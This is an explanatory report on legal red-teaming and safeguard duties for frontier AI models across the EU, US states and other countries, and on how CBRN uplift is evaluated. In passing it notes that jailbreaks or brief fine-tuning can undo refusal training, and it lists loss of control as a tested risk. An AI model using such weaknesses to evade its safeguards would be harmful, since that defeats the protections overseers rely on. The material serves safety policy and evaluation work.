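# Red-team testing and technical safeguards as legal obligations for frontier AI providers

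## How red-teaming and safeguards became legal duties

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it as an adversary would, to find out what harm it could do or help someone do. Technical safeguards are measures that lower that risk, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use or limiting who has access. AI companies adopted both practices voluntarily. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and several US states have made them legal duties for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Laws usually identify these models by the total computation used to train them, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). The company that develops such a model and makes it available is a "provider" in EU law and a "developer" in US statutes.

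### How a model learns to refuse

Training begins with the model repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text in a very large body of text. After each prediction, software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. This stage produces a base model, which has learned much of what the text contained, including dangerous material, but follows instructions poorly.

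Companies then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) divides RLHF into four steps. First, people write good answers to a set of prompts. Second, the company trains the base model further on these examples, so that it starts to follow instructions. Third, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and the company uses the rankings to train a separate reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Finally, the main model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the main model to favour answers that score well. In refusal training, companies use RLHF or a similar method to teach the model to refuse certain requests. For example, if the raters prefer a refusal whenever someone asks for help with a weapon, the model learns to refuse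 such requests.

RLHF changes which answers a model tends to give, but it has no step that finds and deletes the underlying knowledge, so the ability to give harmful answers can remain. Spelda and Stritecky describe RLHF as a way of adapting a model to a task, with no guarantee of safety. Raters give incomplete or inconsistent preferences, the reward model may generalise wrongly from them, and nobody can list every harmful thing that such a general model might be able to do. A jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, can bring the ability back, and so can a little extra training. Spelda and Stritecky cite work by Qi and colleagues in which training on fewer than 100 examples broke a model's safety training.

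A rule about dangerous models therefore has to specify whether it applies to a model as released, with its safeguards, or to the model's underlying capabilities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applied to underlying capabilities. It covered models that could, for example, make it substantially easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, even if they reached users with safeguards against that use.

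### What red-teaming is

The "red" in red-teaming comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency brought the idea into computing, using teams that attacked classified systems to find weaknesses to fix. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

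Executive Order 14110 defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". EU law uses the term "adversarial testing". In practice, testers mostly prompt a model, by hand or with the help of other models, to find gaps left by its safety training. The company then retrains the model on the prompts that succeeded, and the testers test it again.

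Unlike red-teaming, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can run it on two models and compare the results. Red-teamers change their approach according to what they find, then report a list of failures and roughly how much effort each one took. An empty list is hard to interpret, because the model may be sound or the team may have been too weak to find its failures. The executive order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to develop benchmarks for harmful capabilities and, as a separate task, procedures for red-teaming.

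Those procedures mattered because AI red-teaming had few of its own. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) drew on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. The AI papers did not report a preparatory stage or a stage of vulnerability analysis, both of which are standard in cybersecurity. A programmer can often close a conventional security hole with a small change to the code, but many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, so a finding may lead only to another layer of protection around the model. Majumdar and colleagues argue more broadly that military red teams existed to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, while AI companies mostly test a model they have already built and pay little attention to the software and people around it. Lawmakers were about to make red-teaming compulsory before specialists had agreed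 on what it should include.

### From pledges to statutes

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). In the first commitment, the companies promised internal and external red-teaming for every major public release of a model more powerful than those then on the market (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). They promised to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, the use of tools and control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal harms such as discrimination. They also promised to publish results. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last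 until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order directed the Department of Commerce to require companies developing the most powerful models, or intending to, to report their training plans, the protection of their model weights and their red-team results. Until NIST issued guidance, the report had to include any testing the company had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Until the definition was refined, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

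The order required companies to report red-team results but not to run the tests, so a company that had done little testing had few results to report. Still, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), companies had by October 2024 notified the Department of Commerce of red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. It was one of 78 executive actions rescinded in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

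Meanwhile, voluntary commitments had become international. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among them, and others joined later. The new requirement was that each company publish a written safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The text, reproduced in the AI policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed companies to define in advance the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and to explain how they would stay below them. If no mitigation could keep a model below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it. On paper, this went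 well beyond the promises of 2023, but each company set its own thresholds, with outside input, and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

California's legislature tried to take part of that judgement away from the companies. Senate Bill 1047, which it passed in August 2024, applied to models that had taken more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), before training a model, a provider would have needed a written safety protocol and the means to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have had to keep test records detailed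 enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

Much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not reject regulation altogether, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted."

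The argument about size has some force, because training computation is only a rough guide to what people can do with a model. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that US bills still often select models by training computation. Lawmakers instead changed the duties the bills impose. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047 from the same senator, Scott Wiener, that centres on disclosure. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the similar RAISE Act that December, and Illinois had approved its own bill, SB 315, by mid-2026. None of the three contains SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and only the Illinois law makes outside evaluation of models compulsory. In CSIS's reading, the heaviest proposals failed and those closest to existing company practice became law.

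By then the EU had gone further. Its AI Act of June 2024 places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most advanced models, whose effects could spread widely across the European market. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". According to Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should do this particularly before first putting a model on the market, and may use internal or independent testers. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, so providers should use the consolidated text rather than older copies.

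### Four kinds of legal force

These instruments bind providers in very different ways, though news reports often conflate them. Article 55 directly requires testing, so a provider whose model falls within its scope breaches the Act if it does no adversarial testing, whatever its own policies contain. The testing is judged against the state of the art, which the provider does not set.

Some laws, such as SB 53, require providers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The provider's own framework sets much of the standard, and a regulator can check the company's conduct against it. This makes a broken commitment easier to catch than an unambitious one. A detailed framework also gives the regulator more to enforce than a vague one, so companies have an incentive to keep their frameworks vague.

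The Seoul commitments are voluntary. They contain no penalties and name no enforcing authority, though a company that falls short risks its reputation. They still influenced later law considerably, since the published safety framework is now central to the state statutes.

A government can issue a one-off order without new legislation because the executive uses powers it already has. In June 2026, for instance, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Such an order can take effect far sooner than a statute, but it can also end just as quickly. Executive Order 14110 set up continuing reporting rather than a one-off intervention, but it also rested on executive authority and lasted less than fifteen months.

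### How a voluntary code can prove compliance

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to test according to the state of the art but doesn't describe what that is. The EU filled much of the gap with a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that they meet their obligations.

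The arrangement depends on an assessment required by Article 56, in which the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, decide whether a code covers the duties in the Act and publish their conclusion. They have assessed this code, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that it is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. It also promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods. To show compliance, a provider must follow the code, not just sign it, and the most important chapter for frontier models is the one on safety and security.

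The code is also provisional. Providers may rely on it until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers that comply with such a standard get a stronger benefit, a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities start by assuming that they meet the duties the standard covers.

A provider that does not sign the code has the same duties as one that does, but it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories, but it has the same obligation as Google and OpenAI, which both signed, to carry out and document adversarial testing of any model within the scope of Article 55.

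## Working out which laws apply to a model

Whether a provider must legally test a model depends mainly on how much computation went into training it, how much the company earns, and where and when the company makes the model available. Several laws can apply to the same model. The table compares six laws that place duties on providers of powerful models. Words in quotation marks come from the statutes.

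| Law | Which models and providers | What the provider must do | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk above 10^25 FLOPs, and the Commission can designate models below that line | "perform model evaluation", "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing" | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
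| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOPs; the main duties fall only on providers with revenue over $500 million | "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that "describes how" the provider approaches risk assessment | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | As in California | The same verbs, for a framework that "describes in detail how" the provider handles risk assessment | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
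| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | 1 January 2027; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | As in New York |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Systems from 10^26 FLOPs that also meet conditions on technology and impact | Identify, assess and mitigate risks, and monitor safety incidents | 22 January 2026 | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Services open to the public that can shape opinion or mobilise people, whatever the model's size | Carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm | 15 August 2023 | No sum of their own; other laws set the fines, and regulators can suspend a service |

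Of the six laws, only the EU's explicitly requires adversarial testing. The US statutes mostly require large providers to publish how they assess risk and then follow what they published.

### Estimating training computation

A provider can roughly estimate a model's training computation before training starts by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. The parameters are mostly the model's weights, and a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, bringing the total to about six.

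Take a model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOPs

The model's training compute is 2.4 times the EU threshold and about a quarter of the threshold in the three US states and South Korea. If the provider offers the model in the EU, the AI Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, so the provider must carry out adversarial testing. None of the three state laws covers the model, however much the company earns. The provider would have to train a model of the same size on about 83 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 floating-point operations.

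Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. For these models, the formula counts only the parameters used per token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion at a time would need 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs for the same 20 trillion tokens, so it would only just cross the EU threshold despite having five times as many parameters in total.

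The state definitions count computation from the first training run and from any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data), reinforcement learning or other material modification. If the provider in the example later used 8 × 10^25 FLOPs for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.04 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model in all three states. Recital 111 of the AI Act also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the state definitions do not mention. A provider close to a threshold therefore needs to keep a running count for each model under each law, and the totals for the same model may differ between laws.

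### When EU law requires adversarial testing

Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 51*, classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", as measured by technical tools such as benchmarks. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. The 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption. A provider above it may contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not present systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

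A provider that contests the presumption must still notify the European Commission. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists notification first among the extra duties for models with systemic risk, and Article 52 requires it within two weeks of the provider meeting the condition or learning that it will. Providers of other general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but Article 55 does not require them to do adversarial testing.

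The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the rules apply to companies outside the EU that place a model on the EU market, whether through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), a download, a cloud service or an application. Internal use can also count as placing a model on the market if the provider needs the model to supply a product or service to others, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that modifies someone else's model does not automatically become the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

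The provider of a model with systemic risk must test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

The AI Office could not enforce these duties for the first year. Its powers to investigate and fine began on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains, and the amendments to the Act that summer did not delay them. Providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

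### What the three US states require

California, New York and Illinois use the same core regulatory template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three define a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Any company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer", or large provider for short.

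Every provider above the computation threshold must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Under the statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the report must include the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A provider could complete this report without running any safety tests. Providers must report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers.

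Large providers must do considerably more. Their safety framework must address ten topics, including how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply mitigations, and use third parties to check both. Their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments carried out under the framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The statute requires summaries of risk assessments in transparency reports only from large providers, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes them as part of every provider's report.

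These core duties do not include red-teaming. It becomes compulsory only if a large provider promises it in its framework, since all three statutes penalise breaches of the framework. An analysis for the California Legislature described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and as relying on transparency to ensure safety.

This design's weakness was already visible by mid-2026. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) points to xAI, which complied with California's SB 53 by publishing a short framework that described its risk mitigation in general terms. He sees no realistic way to use the law to demand the level of detail that xAI's competitors normally provide. New York's wording is slightly stricter because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the provider handles each topic. New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules and consider further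 reporting requirements. But Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could oversee California software companies as closely as a federal department could.

All three laws limit "catastrophic risk" to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Risk from information publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form does not count, unless the only other source is another foundation model. As CSIS notes, EU law also covers societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, so testing designed for California may leave part of Article 55 unaddressed.

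The general penalty clauses in all three statutes also name only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOPs must still publish its transparency report, but these clauses set no fine for failing to do so. The maximum fine for large developers is low by EU standards, although a company could commit several violations at once.

#### Differences between the states

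California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Many descriptions still in circulation predate the amendment. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison includes a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with one that contains neither the ban nor those penalties.

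The amendment also changed who counts as a large provider. RAISE originally applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A well-funded start-up with no product on sale could have met that test. Under the revenue test, it would have to produce a transparency report and incident reports but no safety framework, however capable its model was.

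New York kept some features that California lacks. A large provider may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names the company, its main owners and its contacts. The provider must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. The Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for their academic research on AI models.

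Illinois followed with a law signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its own disclosure requirement begins on 1 January 2027, and disclosures must be renewed yearly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the framework and the audit until 2028 but does not delay transparency reports, so providers should plan to publish them from 2027. Large providers must supply their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The audit is the main addition. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programmes for California and New York to need only modest changes apart from the audit.

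#### Companies that build on other people's models

These laws do not cover most businesses that use AI. In New York, a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses, licenses or hosts other developers' models or builds applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

It is harder to tell which laws apply to a company that fine-tunes another developer's model. If anyone can download the weights, the company can retrain the model itself, and the state definitions count the computation used for both the original training run and later modifications. Taken literally, these definitions might make the company a developer of a frontier model even if it only modestly fine-tunes a model above 10^26 FLOPs. The statutes have no minimum comparable to the one-third threshold in the EU guidelines.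 The company needs legal advice before it releases the modified model, particularly if its revenue exceeds $500 million.

### South Korea, China, Japan and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act takes an approach between those of the EU and the US. Article 32 requires operators of the most computation-intensive systems to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. It does not prescribe adversarial testing. Under the implementing decree, Article 32 covers a model only if it reaches 10^26 FLOPs and also meets conditions on how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. An operator that neglects these duties faces a fine only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem, and the government announced a grace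 period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

Whether China's interim measures apply depends on the service rather than the model. They cover generative AI offered to the public in mainland China, including services from abroad, and exclude systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public there. A service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The assessment focuses heavily on political and other prohibited content, and the accompanying standard includes minimum refusal rates. The 200-billion-parameter model in the example above would fall under these rules if its provider offered such a service to the public in mainland China, and so would a model a hundredth of its size.

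Japan's 2025 AI promotion law calls for companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate problems and give advice, but it sets no fines. Britain has no statute that requires providers to red-team frontier models. It relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests the models by voluntary agreement with the companies.

### The dispute over computation thresholds

Newsom's objection to the size test in SB 1047 applies equally to SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The legislature acknowledged the problem in the law's opening findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

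One technical objection to fixed thresholds is that, over time, they will miss models as capable as those they once covered, because better data and training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model trained on a large model's outputs acquires much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. EU guidelines treat a smaller variant as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from was one, as Technology's Legal Edge reports, but that classification brings only the lighter duties.

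Training totals also exclude computation used after training, though a model may solve much harder problems when it can reason for longer or use outside tools. A model trained only on genetic sequences could be useful for designing a pathogen, but the state laws would probably not cover it at any size, because they apply only to models with broad training data and general-purpose outputs. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for such models, which the states did not copy.

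A threshold can also apply too broadly. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will exceed any fixed threshold, including some whose models have no unusual abilities. An EU provider can try to rebut the presumption, but the US state laws include no such procedure.

Defenders of computation thresholds reply that the alternatives are worse as a first filter. A company usually knows its computation budget before training, but it can measure capabilities only once there is a model to test. If the law applied only to models with proven dangerous capabilities, a provider would have to test its model to learn whether the law required testing. A high threshold also spares small companies that expense. On this view, the threshold is a way to select which companies must test for danger, not a measure of how dangerous a particular model is.

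California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 1 January 2027 and recommend changes. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A definition based on computation meets the first two criteria well but the third less well, because outsiders generally depend on the provider's own figures or on estimates.

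The defence is persuasive for models above the computation threshold, since an unnecessary assessment costs a large company relatively little. It is much less persuasive for models below the threshold, because the law may not require anyone to assess them. Among the laws with such a threshold, the EU's handles this problem best because the Commission can designate a model of any size. But the Commission needs evidence to do so, and Article 55 does not require a provider to produce it for a model that is below 10^25 FLOPs and has not been classified. Designation may therefore depend on evidence from outside researchers or from harm that has already occurred.

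The three states have no power to designate models. California can change its threshold only through new legislation, because the final text of SB 53 dropped an earlier proposal to let the attorney general update the definitions, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. Providers should therefore use thresholds only as a guide to legal coverage. A company whose smaller model performs unusually well in biology or hacking has reason to test it whether or not a statute applies.

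### Federal attempts to override the state laws

A valid federal statute can override state law, which is called pre-emption. The White House and some members of Congress have sought this for AI since 2025, arguing that companies should not face differing state rules. In summer 2025, Congress dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill.

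The administration then tried other means of pressure. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible restrictions on federal funding, according to CSIS. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would pre-empt existing and future state laws. The executive order did not repeal any state law, and a state law stays in force until a court blocks it, the state changes it or Congress overrides it.

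Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 changed the debate, because the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House considered requiring government review before release, but its June order set up only a voluntary scheme. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models, also made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither the order nor the agreements replaced the state statutes or created a general duty to test.

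The most detailed proposal in Congress that summer was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would impose federal transparency and incident-reporting duties similar to those in state laws and create a system of outside audits. The Department of Commerce could set minimum standards for the quality of safety frameworks, which would address frameworks that technically comply but contain little. In exchange, the draft would override for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

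Commentators disagree about how much state law that phrase would pre-empt. The draft's definition of development includes training a model, evaluating it before release and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds. This covers much of what the laws in California, New York and Illinois regulate, and some commentators think the clause would override only those three laws and future ones like them. Bullock expects courts to read the clause more broadly and to consider what a state law does in practice. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that federal slaughterhouse rules pre-empted a California ban on selling certain meat, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated.

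On that reading, the draft would also override parts of a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly some state laws on chatbot safety for children. It would block new state laws on development through 2029. An exemption for activities after deployment would save some state laws, but Bullock thinks it would not protect a law that companies could satisfy only by changing how they train a model. He considers the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but would not want it passed without narrower pre-emption. His objection matters especially for testing law, because three years is a long time to bar states from responding to new capabilities.

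By September 2026, Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was drafting a safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Congressional sources said it was the only proposal with a chance of passing before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Companies and advocacy groups had seen draft text, but it was not public. Cruz said the bill addressed catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. OpenAI urged Congress to act before adjourning.

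Other members wanted stricter rules. Representative Ro Khanna proposed certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that month to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law. Unless Congress enacts a bill with a pre-emption clause, a provider should keep preparing for the New York and Illinois dates in January 2027.

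The state laws already allow federal rules to replace some of their requirements. California and New York can accept a provider's compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of their own incident-reporting rules. Illinois allows a provider to meet its whole Act this way, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits at least as strict as its own. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a provider's contract with a federal agency. Even if Congress overrode every state law, EU law would still require a provider to conduct adversarial testing and document it for the Commission.

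## Choosing which dangers to test for and what result would count

Once a provider knows which laws cover its model, it has to decide which dangers to test for and what result would oblige it to act. The EU's Code of Practice starts with a list of kinds of danger, while the US state laws start with a defined amount of harm.

### The dangers on the legal lists

The Code's safety and security chapter, available from the European Commission, names four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must assess:

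- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier to obtain or much more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
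- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

These four are a minimum. The provider must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes major accidents, damage to public mental health and concentration of power. From its list, the provider then picks out the risks that are specific to the most advanced models, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread widely.

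California's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower. It requires a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The law firm Goodwin (2025) contrasts this focus with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. A model that helped someone swing an election would raise a specified risk under the Code, but swinging an election alone would not meet California's definition.

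The figure of 50 people is a policy choice. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Whatever the number, a provider has to work out which of a model's abilities could lead to harm on that scale and then measure those abilities, because it cannot test for casualties directly.

### Turning a scenario into a test

The Code requires providers to write scenarios for each risk they identify and to map the pathways by which the model could lead to harm. A useful scenario specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what resources they have and which steps they must complete. The provider can then test the steps where a model's help would matter most.

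In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) worked through this process for a model that Amazon had not yet released. They first defined the attacker as a non-expert with a little relevant education, then set a minimum and maximum level of knowledge for each type of weapon. For biology, for example, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the field.

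The researchers then fixed the target, the harmful agent and the budget, which was $7,500 for a lone attacker in three of the four areas. The attacker's goal was to cause at least 100 casualties, except in the nuclear scenario, which involved smuggling material. The researchers also divided each attack into stages, such as acquiring resources and evading security. Experts who didn't know which participants had used the model scored each stage of the written plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. Separate scores show which stages a model helps with, as well as whether it helps at all.

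Nobody can ethically carry out the attack, so every such test uses a proxy, a safer task that resembles the dangerous one. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers should first check how well performance on a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks. Writing a plan is a fairly distant proxy for building a working weapon, because it doesn't test the practical skill needed to build one. Laboratory work with a harmless virus is a closer proxy for making a dangerous one, but the test takes much longer.

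### Measuring uplift

For misuse risks, the most relevant quantity is often uplift, the difference between what people achieve with the model and what they achieve without it. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as a ratio:

U = performance with the model ÷ performance without the model

People in the comparison group should have the tools they would normally use, such as a search engine. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that the model may have given people a new ability, although in a small trial a score of zero may be bad luck.

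The ratio alone doesn't show the absolute size of the change. U is 5 whether success rises from 1% to 5% or from 10% to 50%, but the first change adds four successes per hundred attempts and the second adds forty, so a provider should report both rates alongside the ratio. It should also state the study design and the quantity it estimated, because, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out, the word "uplift" specifies neither.

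#### Why a harmful answer is not enough

A red-team transcript in which a model explains how to make something dangerous does not by itself prove uplift, because there is no comparison group and the same person might have found the information with a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues add that red-team exercises usually end as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could have acted on it. The answer may also contain errors that a novice would miss, and the professional tester who obtained it may be far more skilled than the attacker in the scenario.

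The two measures gave different results in the Amazon study. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of biological cases and 69% of chemical ones, with the other two areas in between. All four areas exceeded the study's 10% threshold for expert-level instruction, but Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only in the radiological area.

The legal definitions also imply a comparison with what someone could do without the model, because California's excludes publicly accessible information and the Code's refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry". A harmful transcript is still useful evidence that a safeguard failed, but a transcript that looks harmless may be falsely reassuring, because a novice could learn a great deal from hours of answers that each seem innocent.

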